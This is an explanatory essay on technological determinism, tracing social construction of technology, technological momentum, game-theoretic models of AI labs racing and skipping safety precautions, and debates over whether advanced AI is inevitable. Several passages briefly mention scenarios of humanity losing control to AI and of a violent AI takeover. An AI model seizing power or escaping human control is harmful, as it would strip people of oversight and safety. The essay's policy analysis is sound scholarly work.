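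Their best-known example is the bicycle, which Feenberg's *Democratic Rationalization* uses to argue against technological determinism. Early racing bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. The big wheel made the high-wheeler fast but unstable. A bicycle with two equal wheels was safer but less exciting, and it suited people who wanted transport. The two designs shared the market for years. People could see the bicycle as a sporting machine or as a way to get about, an ambiguity Pinch and Bijker called "interpretative flexibility". *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists groups involved in the 1870s, including manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether.

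The theory calls the end of such a disagreement "closure". *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes, describes how the air-filled tyre helped bring it about. Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. Those cyclists accepted the tyre because it made them faster.

Social groups therefore decided what counted as a good bicycle, but not how fast air tyres were. Had the tyres been slow, the racers would presumably have gone on ignoring them. The bicycle is good evidence that technical merit alone doesn't determine which design succeeds, but not that merit hardly matters. It may also make choosing a technology look easier than it usually is, because a person can buy a bicycle, unlike an electricity grid, without anybody else having to change anything.

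The groups also had very unequal resources. A manufacturer and a woman who wanted a safer bicycle both had opinions about the design, but only the manufacturer had a factory to build it in. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a critical survey of the approach, recommends using organisational sociology and political economy to account for such structural influences.

The philosopher Feenberg drew a political conclusion from this research. If a technical problem usually has more than one workable solution, people choose among them, and claims of technical necessity deserve suspicion. His best evidence is the British debate on the Factory Bill of 1844, which proposed to limit the work of women and children. Factory owners treated child workers as an "imperative" of machines that had been built for children to operate. Sir James Graham, speaking for the owners, said that shorter hours would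 conflict with the depreciation of the machinery and be "fatal" in the race against foreign competitors.

The regulators eventually won, and the predicted disaster did not come. Factory work became more intensive. Children became learners instead of workers, and they later brought more skill and discipline to their jobs, which machinery designers came to take for granted. Somebody had to tend the machines, but it didn't have to be a child. The episode shows how easily people can present the cheapest way of meeting a requirement as the requirement itself, especially when they would have to pay for a different way. One failed prediction doesn't show that all such warnings are false, and shorter hours probably did cost some owners money.

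Winner accepted that social forces shape machines, but he thought purely social explanations implied that the machines themselves don't matter. He separated technologies that require a particular social arrangement from those that are only strongly compatible with one. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command under any kind of government. Solar panels suit local control but do not guarantee it. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that a cotton mill would still need authority after a revolution, because the steam engine fixed the hours of work. He was right that the workers all have to keep the same hours, but they could set those hours by vote.

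Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed, is a case of strong compatibility. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on large farms. It cut harvesting costs by five to seven dollars a ton, and researchers bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to withstand it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who claimed that the researchers had plotted this, and the growers who gave up had not chosen it. But the harvester could also pick tomatoes on a small farm. Its price and the lower costs of larger rivals squeezed the small growers, and a cheaper machine, or one that several farms shared, might have saved more of them.

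### Why old systems are harder to change

Winner observed that people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology, and that the choice shrinks as equipment, investment and habits build up. Hughes had built his theory of technological momentum around this change in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply. He held that a technical system is easier to shape when it is young than when it is large and established, which puts him between the two camps. Sociologists are mostly right about how systems begin, while writers such as Winner and Ellul are closer to the truth about what they become. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) stresses that the technology still does not drive itself in this account, because its course depends on social pressures and constraints as well as technical possibilities.

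Britain was slow to adopt large electricity systems, and Hughes told American Heritage that this was because the British valued their local governments. A regional network did not suit a patchwork of small authorities, and they rejected it for many years.

This left them worse off, because large networks have a real technical advantage. Suppose one town uses 10 megawatts in the evening, mostly for lighting, and 2 at midday. The factories in the next town use 10 megawatts at midday and 2 in the evening. If each town supplies itself, they need power stations with a total capacity of 20 megawatts. If a cable joins them, they need only 12, leaving aside any reserve for breakdowns. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's theory, attributes the growth of giant power stations and continental grids to savings of this kind. The technical advantage helps explain why Britain began to build a national grid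 in the late 1920s, but the politics of local government explain much of the delay.

Once a grid exists, more and more people gain reasons to keep it. Manufacturers make equipment for it, colleges train engineers to run it, lenders wait to be repaid and households buy appliances that plug into it. Hughes said that inventors in large corporations such as General Motors mostly make minor adjustments to a technology that tends to hold its course. By the counterfactual test, momentum increases the number of people who would have to want something different for the outcome to change. In the 1890s a town council could keep out a regional power company, but no single council could have undone the national grid in 1950. The British writer David Collingridge described the resulting problem in 1980. While a technology is young enough to change easily, nobody knows enough about its effects to say how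 to change it.

Technological systems can also lose momentum. *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, by Hirsh and Sovacool, describes three decades of massive change in the American electricity industry. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds the three phases in its title to those Hughes described. A grid keeps going because people pay their bills, replace worn-out parts and lend more money, and any of them may stop. The metaphor of momentum is therefore misleading if it suggests a heavy object that keeps moving without a push.

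### From a larger AI model to the revenue of the next one

A frontier lab's decision to train a larger model can set off a chain much like the one Landes described. The chips, data centre and electricity can cost far more than the lab has, so the lab, or the company that builds for it, borrows. The loans have to be repaid, and the lab may be counting on its next model to earn the money.

| Link | What is physically required | What is a business choice |
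|---|---|---|
| Larger model to chips | More computation, if the training method stays the same | Whether to build a larger model or improve the method, and how soon to finish |
| Chips to data centre | Space, cooling and fast connections between chips | Where to build, and whether to own or rent |
| Data centre to power | Electricity for the chips and for removing their heat | Whether to wait for a grid connection or generate power on site |
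| Power and chips to debt | Nothing, though suppliers want payment | Whether to borrow, sell shares, spend profits or grow more slowly |
| Debt to revenue from the next model | Nothing, though the loan contract sets dates for repayment | Whether to rely on a future model or on income from existing ones |

Even a technology's physical requirements leave companies more choice than they seem to. Suppose, using made-up round figures, that training a model takes 240 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A company with 100,000 chips finishes in 100 days, and a company with 50,000 finishes in 200. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the faster company needs a supply of 150 megawatts and the slower one needs 75, though both use 360 million kilowatt-hours in total.

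The model and the training method therefore fix the total computation and, for a given kind of chip, the total energy. The number of chips and the size of the power supply depend largely on the deadline. A lab needs a minimum number of chips because a large model won't fit on a few, and it also needs chips to serve its customers. But much of the demand for chips and power comes from the schedule rather than the model. Competition from other companies may drive that schedule, but that pressure doesn't come from the technology itself.

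Debt makes it harder to change course. Suppose the faster company borrows $4 billion for its chips and buildings at 8 per cent interest, and repays the loan in five equal yearly parts. In the first year it owes $800 million of the loan and $320 million in interest, a total of $1.12 billion, whether the chips are training a model or standing idle. Graham raised much the same problem about factory machinery in 1844. A researcher who wants to stop for six months has to contend with a payment she never agreed to.

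The lenders require only money, however, which the company could raise by selling access to the models it already has or by renting out its chips. It needs income from the next model only if those sources fall short, or if it has promised its investors faster growth than its existing models and chips can provide. Somebody at the company made that promise or signed that loan before the next model existed.

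How long the commitment lasts depends on what the company has bought. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, while a power station can run for decades. A company that wanted to slow down could do so most cheaply when its chips needed replacing, unless it had also signed long contracts for power. Reverse adaptation might keep it from wanting to, because managers who have paid for an enormous data centre have a reason to prefer research that needs one, just as NASA had a reason to propose new missions. This could be tested if a method that needed far less computation worked equally well. The managers might let some of the chips go, or they might look for a bigger model to train on them.

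## Does competition force developers to do what none of them wants?

Labs often try to finish their next model in 100 days rather than 200 because another lab might finish first. Several heads of frontier labs have said they would rather go more slowly if everyone else did. If they mean it, each lab is hurrying because the others are, and the whole industry moves at a pace that none of its members would choose. This is the competitive sense of the technological imperative. It is harder to dismiss than the claim that people must build whatever they can, because it assumes only that labs act in their own interest.

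### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a general account of this pressure in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He treated technological determinism as a family of claims, though he thought scholars mostly used the term to dismiss claims they disliked. The claims differ in how far they say technology develops independently of what people want, and in how strongly they say it shapes society. A claim can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. The tomato harvester, for example, transformed Californian farming, but researchers chose to develop it.

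Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right within limits, the most important being the scale at which they look. A historian who looks closely at the early bicycle finds that people disagreed about what it was for, while one who compares dozens of countries over two centuries finds railways, rifles and electricity grids in almost all of them and hardly sees the local disagreements.

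Dafoe explained the large-scale pattern by a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising around them. Some combinations make a society richer or better at fighting. Those societies conquer their neighbours, outgrow them or frighten them into copying, so the effective combinations spread and the others disappear. Nobody has to intend this or like the result. Dafoe regarded this mechanism as a special case of a broader theory in which societies select technologies by many criteria, including the tastes and meanings that sociologists study. Those other criteria have more influence where military and economic competition is weak.

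American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and the government that took power in 1868 built railways, modern industry and a conscript army. Several of its leaders had earlier wanted to drive the foreigners out. On the counterfactual test, their original wishes made little difference to whether Japan industrialised, because a government that refused would probably have lost the country's independence. They had more power over how Japan modernised, and at different times they modelled its armed forces on those of France, Prussia and Britain.

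The mechanism is weaker over short periods and between rivals who can't easily harm each other. It also favours whatever makes a society strong, which may not make its members better off. Competition favours a technology only while its owner survives to enjoy the advantage, but it doesn't account for later harm, which matters for AI. It would favour a technology that made its owner stronger for ten years, even if the technology then destroyed everybody.

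Sociologists object that such accounts leave out the people and institutions that make the choices. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) raises this objection to two recent scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI. Both scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička cites Dafoe to define determinism and does not directly criticise his mechanism, but the same objection applies to it. In 1868, for example, one Japanese faction defeated another; the country did not decide as a single actor.

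Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's picture of technology as an open door: people open it by inventing something, then decide whether to walk through. Dafoe's obvious answer is that a country that rejects a technology while its enemies adopt it may not survive. That answer works only if the enemies really are adopting it, and it is weakened more by another of Jedlička's points, that a false belief can make itself true. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. A race can start in the same way, when two governments each wrongly believe that the other is racing. Both then race, which gives each of them good evidence for its original belief.

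### A race to finish first

Dafoe's mechanism works on whole societies over decades. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a much shorter race between several teams, each trying to build the first very powerful AI and able to go faster by skipping safety precautions.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's level of safety, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", e. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad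 as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and μ and enmity both equal 1. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. The benefit of winning instead of the rival equals the probability that the AI works, which is the team's level of safety, so the team gains 0.01 times that level. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.01 times one half. Lowering safety therefore benefits the team until safety reaches 0.5. With n teams and enmity e, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

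At that point the winner has an even chance of causing a disaster. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. Neither team wants the lower payoff, but a team can't raise its own by acting alone.

The formulas for other cases give these probabilities of disaster:

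| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity always makes it safer. A higher μ also makes it safer, because skill then counts for more and skipped precautions for less. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip precautions, while a team that doesn't know acts as if it were average. Whether it is more dangerous still for teams to know their rivals' capabilities depends on the other parameters, as the last two rows show. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak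 teams skip precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, for an expected payoff of at most 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it the same expected payoff, because the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success and the second team values that success half as much as its own. The second team therefore has no reason to cut its safety further, and neither does the leader. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety would be 0.2.

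The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas real labs can watch their rivals and change their minds. This difference matters a lot for the result about information.

### Two labs, two games

A simpler game shows why the labs' exact preferences matter. Two labs each choose whether to pace or race. The payoffs below include everything their leaders care about, such as money, reputation and the danger of an accident.

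| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, 1 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other lab does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other lab paces itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the other lab races. Both labs therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced themselves.

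The assurance game changes only the payoff from racing alone, which is now 2.5. That is less than the 3 from pacing together, so neither lab gains by abandoning mutual pacing. But mutual racing is stable too, since a lab that paces while the other races gets only 1 instead of 2. A lab's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pace. If that probability is p, pacing brings 3p + (1 − p) on average and racing brings 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so pacing is at least as good when p is two-thirds or more. For example, if a lab thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of pacing, it should race, for an average of 2.25 against 2. At 80 per cent it should pace, for 2.6 against 2.4.

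In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the other lab is pacing doesn't help, because a lab that is sure of it gains most by racing. The leading labs will keep racing unless somebody changes the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 for racing alone would cut its payoff from 4 to 2.5 and turn the dilemma into the assurance game. In that game, only distrust keeps the labs racing, and reliable verification can remove that distrust.

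Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can give labs a reason to cooperate. Suppose the labs play it every year and each paces only as long as the other has always done so. A lab that races gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so it should keep pacing if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. This arrangement requires each lab to notice when the other races. The arrangement also fails if one year of racing could win the whole contest, because there would be no later years in which to punish the winner.

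### When danger changes the game

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves. In their model, two firms can see each other's progress and choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

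In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that races moves 0.5 faster (g) than one that keeps pace with safety research. Each unit of extra speed adds 2 (α) to the firm's own profit growth and takes 1 (β) from its rival's. If both race, each gains 0.5 × 2 from its own extra speed and loses 0.5 × 1 to its rival's, for a net gain of 0.5. If the disaster rate from racing is below 0.5, both firms do better by racing, and pacing can't last.

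Now suppose the leading firm is sure that its rival will race whatever happens. The rival will take its 0.5 either way, so by slowing down the leader would give up the full 1.0 of growth from its own speed. It will race unless the disaster rate is above 1.0. Between 0.5 and 1.0, much as in the assurance game, both firms prefer pacing together, but racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. In one example, with risk equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns only about 1.5 per cent less than one that races throughout. Above 1.0, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

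Below 0.5, both firms want to race, so competition isn't forcing them to do what neither wants. Game theorists call this "deadlock". The public may still want the firms to stop, since the model counts only the firms' lost profits and a disaster could do far more harm to everybody else. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how the risk of disaster can turn deadlock into a dilemma. Over a whole race, two players who always choose safe development expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe development expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance that no disaster wipes them out. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, both would be better off safe, although the unsafe choice still earns more points in every round.

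Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that can hide a new model until they release it. If a rival takes half a year to find out, a firm that secretly races when g is 0.5 gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. So information helps here, whereas it hurt in *Racing to the Precipice*. Unlike those in that paper, these firms can respond to a rival's move, which makes cheating less attractive if the rival will see it soon.

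Even so, learning sooner that a rival has stopped isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists, each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, and would like to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When trust is moderate, faster detection at first makes waiting more tempting and can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

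### Which game are the labs playing?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in July 2026, called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. But that risk exists in both games, since a lab that paces alone gets 1 in either. The games differ in what a lab would do if it knew its rivals were pacing.

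At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his reply: "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's similar condition for a pause, that leading labs in several countries stop together and can each check that the others have stopped. Taken at face value, these statements describe an assurance game. But a lab head in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same thing, because a lab that persuades its rivals to slow down and then races gets the highest payoff.

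A better guide is how much of the danger would fall on the winner. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing by either lab or both carries a 15 per cent chance of a disaster worth −6 to each. Racing alone then brings 2.5 (85 per cent of 4 minus 15 per cent of 6), and the lab left behind gets slightly less than zero. Mutual racing brings 0.8, while mutual pacing still brings 3. This is now an assurance game, in which a lab does better to pace if it thinks the other is at least about 63 per cent likely to do so. If the disaster fell only on outsiders, the labs would still be in the prisoner's dilemma.

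With these payoffs the game changes when the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent, so labs that disagree about the danger may be playing different games. A lab that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects 3.5 from racing alone and will race whatever the other does. If the other lab puts the chance at 15 per cent and knows its rival will race, it will race too, because an expected payoff of 0.8 is better than being left behind. One confident lab can therefore keep a frightened one racing, and verification would only confirm to the frightened lab that its rival is racing. Evidence about the danger would help if both labs accepted it.

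The 15 per cent figure comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which applies similar reasoning to two states competing for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically important work. The paper bases the figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as losing control of AI. Those surveys show that many experts are worried, but they don't establish a figure of 15 per cent. A government that thinks the true figure is 1 per cent will reach a different conclusion from the same model.

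*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to avoid this dispute by starting from the belief, held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and if control were kept, the few people who had it could overpower their own government. The paper concludes that states are in an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even poor verification might be enough to sustain restraint.

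This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the military premise, but it is weaker against a company that only expects to sell more software. The one-in-nine figure also assumes that mutual restraint is ten times as valuable as mutual racing. Katzke and Futerman give a case in which a state would race despite the danger. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that a rival will build one if it holds back, and it fears both outcomes equally, it will build its own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that a state can influence whether its rival races, so it shouldn't treat the 20 per cent as fixed.

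The size of the lead also matters. In the assurance game, suppose one lab is so far ahead that it could pace alone and still get a payoff of 2.2 instead of 1. Pacing is then its best choice even if the other lab races, at least until the lead runs out. Roussel and colleagues found that mutual racing is most likely when the two sides are nearly level. But a large lead can also result in the leader pausing while the laggard races, because the laggard sees the pause as its only chance to overtake.

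People who want to race and people who want to slow down both cite the American lead over China. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and wants the United States to protect its advantage, says the democracies have a substantial lead in compute. Axios reports that Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap in capability. Both can be true, because a country with fewer chips may still copy methods or use its chips better. Even a large American lead would only give the American labs room to slow down together, and wouldn't protect any of them from another American lab a few weeks behind.

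Most of these models also have only two players, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. Trust is much harder to sustain among more players. Suppose five labs play the assurance game, and pacing fails if even one of them races. If each lab thinks each of its four rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of pacing, the chance that all four will is about 66 per cent, just under the two-thirds it needs in order to pace. All five then race, even though each thinks every other lab is probably trustworthy.

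Rivalry may not explain all of the hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into the contest for the prize, the risk each lab imposes on others, and ordinary impatience for returns. The contest would end if one company owned the whole frontier, but that company's investors would still want quick returns.

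## Is the course of invention fixed, or have societies refused what they could build?

Competition can explain why companies hurry, but some people think they would eventually build the same technologies even if nobody hurried. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put this view more boldly than almost anyone since Ellul. They argued that, to a first approximation, physics and economic incentives have already fixed the future of civilisation, and that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever they choose now. They compared humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. In their view, AI that fully replaces human workers is coming, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to build it.

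The three men have a financial interest in this conclusion. They founded Mechanize, which builds and sells to the leading labs simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks such as fixing faulty software. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, criticised the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong and suspected that the founders' stake had shaped their reasoning. Another commenter replied that they had held similar views well before they started the company. Their interest is a good reason to check their evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

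### Inventions that several people made

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with electricity. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany also developed jet engines independently in the 1930s. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day.

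In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, claiming that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought it was the discoveries made only once that needed explaining. The chemist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again.

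Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave two conditions under which discoveries become "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must be paying attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues write as though the first condition were nearly enough. But governments, companies and professions can influence the second, for example by deciding how many physicists to pay to work on nuclear fission, even though they can't erase what physicists already know about it.

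A list of double inventions can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, somebody else would get the result first in about 2.5 per cent of projects. A later study of structural biologists, who register almost every protein structure they work out, found a rate of 2.9 per cent.

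These rates suggest that for most research, nobody else is ready to produce the same result. Suppose a scientist drops a project, and each year there is a 2.5 per cent chance that somebody else publishes the result. The chance that it is still missing after 20 years is 0.975 to the power of 20, or about 60 per cent. But scientists tend to work on the same problems when they expect those problems to matter. If the yearly chance for such a problem is 10 per cent, the chance that the result is still missing after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concluded that the main trunk of science and technology is robust, but the positions of the branches and twigs are not.

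In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter found strong evidence that the main course of invention is largely fixed. He took about 190 historic inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable idea or made a serious attempt, and in 72 cases more than one had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. In a later analysis excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter asked an AI model to estimate when each invention first became possible. Of the 60 made after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of the model's estimate of when they had become straightforward. Potter accepts that these dates are only best guesses.

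Both of Potter's samples contain only inventions that somebody eventually made. If engineers could have built a machine in 1950 but nobody ever has, it doesn't appear in a timeline of historic inventions and can't lengthen the average wait. His figures are good evidence that important inventions seldom depend on one person, but they can't show how many possible inventions societies have passed over.

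Clancy also describes two cases in which scientists lost touch with each other. During the First World War, enemy countries' journals arrived more than a year late, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a type of problem that Soviet mathematicians had studied at length. The separated scientists had started from the same knowledge, so the fact that their work diverged counts against the claim that everyone will invent things in the same order and way.

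Barnett and colleagues' other evidence comes from separate civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, gridded cities, a currency and tax collectors, after more than 10,000 years apart from Europe. The essay also lists the wheel among inventions that distant civilisations developed independently. Luke Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism*, published three weeks later, pointed out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. Drago answered that a handcart needs no animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Whatever the reason, the Aztecs had the wheel and did not put it to the use that seems obvious to us.

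This comparison also rests on very few cases. Techniques could travel overland between Mesopotamia, Egypt and China, so some of their similarities may come from copying. Most of the independent evidence comes from the Americas.

### Whether, when and in what form

Barnett and colleagues treat three claims about a technology as one: that somebody will invent it, that this will happen at about a certain time, and that it will have a certain form and use. The evidence from repeated invention supports the first claim fairly well for important technologies. It gives some support to the second, at least since 1900, and very little to the third. *The inevitability fetish* notes that calling something inevitable "tells us nothing about the shape that it takes". It also objects to people who go from "you can't stop it" to "you should extend it as fast as you can". Whether inevitability would excuse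 the people who build a technology is a separate moral question.

Some critics accept that the eventual outcome is fixed but argue that societies can still affect how and when they reach it. *Water Above the Ocean* is by a self-described technodeterminist, who thinks that how people produce things largely shapes their society. It compares countries that left the British Empire. All of them would probably have become independent eventually, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also notes that water runs downhill, yet some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. A commenter replying to Kulveit similarly noted that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour will stop whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

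Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, so part of the dispute is over how much good a delay would do. Another LessWrong commenter argued that delaying superintelligence by a single generation could change how it turns out, because people would know more about building it well. In his own reply, Barnett argued that faster AI could save billions of lives through medical advances and that a pause would do little to reduce the risk of a violent takeover by AI. Arguing against a slowdown would make little sense if nobody could slow down.

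Kulveit objected that the essay treats humanity's poor co-ordination as permanent, when people might become better at choosing a direction together. A sceptical commenter answered that this might take 100 to 500 years, while the problem would arrive in 10 to 50. That seems a fair worry about relying on civilisation to improve in general, but people have sometimes co-ordinated on a single technology much faster.

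Drago argued that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Nothing in physics requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, and now both can. AI arrived when it did partly because Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and because donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return. Drago has a stake in the argument as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help individual people rather than replace them. One of Drago's arguments for this kind of AI was that agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, still performed poorly in 2025. That argument has since weakened, because by late 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

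Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have refused some technologies, but conclude that attempts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. In their account, countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, but many built nuclear weapons because nothing else was nearly as powerful. They accept human cloning as an apparent exception, but argue that its advantages would take many decades to arrive.

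Drago noticed that this is much narrower than the claim they began with, and also complained that nothing could refute the narrower version, since anyone can declare a technology unimportant once people have given it up. The complaint is fair if we judge a technology's advantage only afterwards. But in several well-documented decisions, officials and scientists recorded what they expected a technology to do before anyone knew whether it would go ahead.

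### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members who met that October advised against it. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to first invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and argued that existing instruments could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. The commissioners opposed an all-out effort by three votes to two.

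The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and powerful members of Congress wanted the United States to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes in which he asked whether the Russians could build one and his advisers said they could. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952.

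The government's own scientific advisers therefore had almost no power over whether to build the bomb, though other scientists had some power over when it was built. The design that Teller favoured in 1950 did not work, so despite Truman's order, no weapon could be built until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design in 1951. Oppenheimer called this later design "technically sweet".

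Truman reportedly told an aide afterwards that there had been no decision to make. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, an American refusal would probably have changed who got the weapon first and when, but not whether anybody built it. Dafoe's mechanism, in which rivalry between countries spreads whatever makes them stronger, fits this case well.

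The United States still chose when to test the first hydrogen bomb. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War, urged the government to postpone the test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test such a weapon. The government went ahead three days before a presidential election. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have agreed, but the United States would have had a good chance of detecting a Soviet test that broke the agreement.

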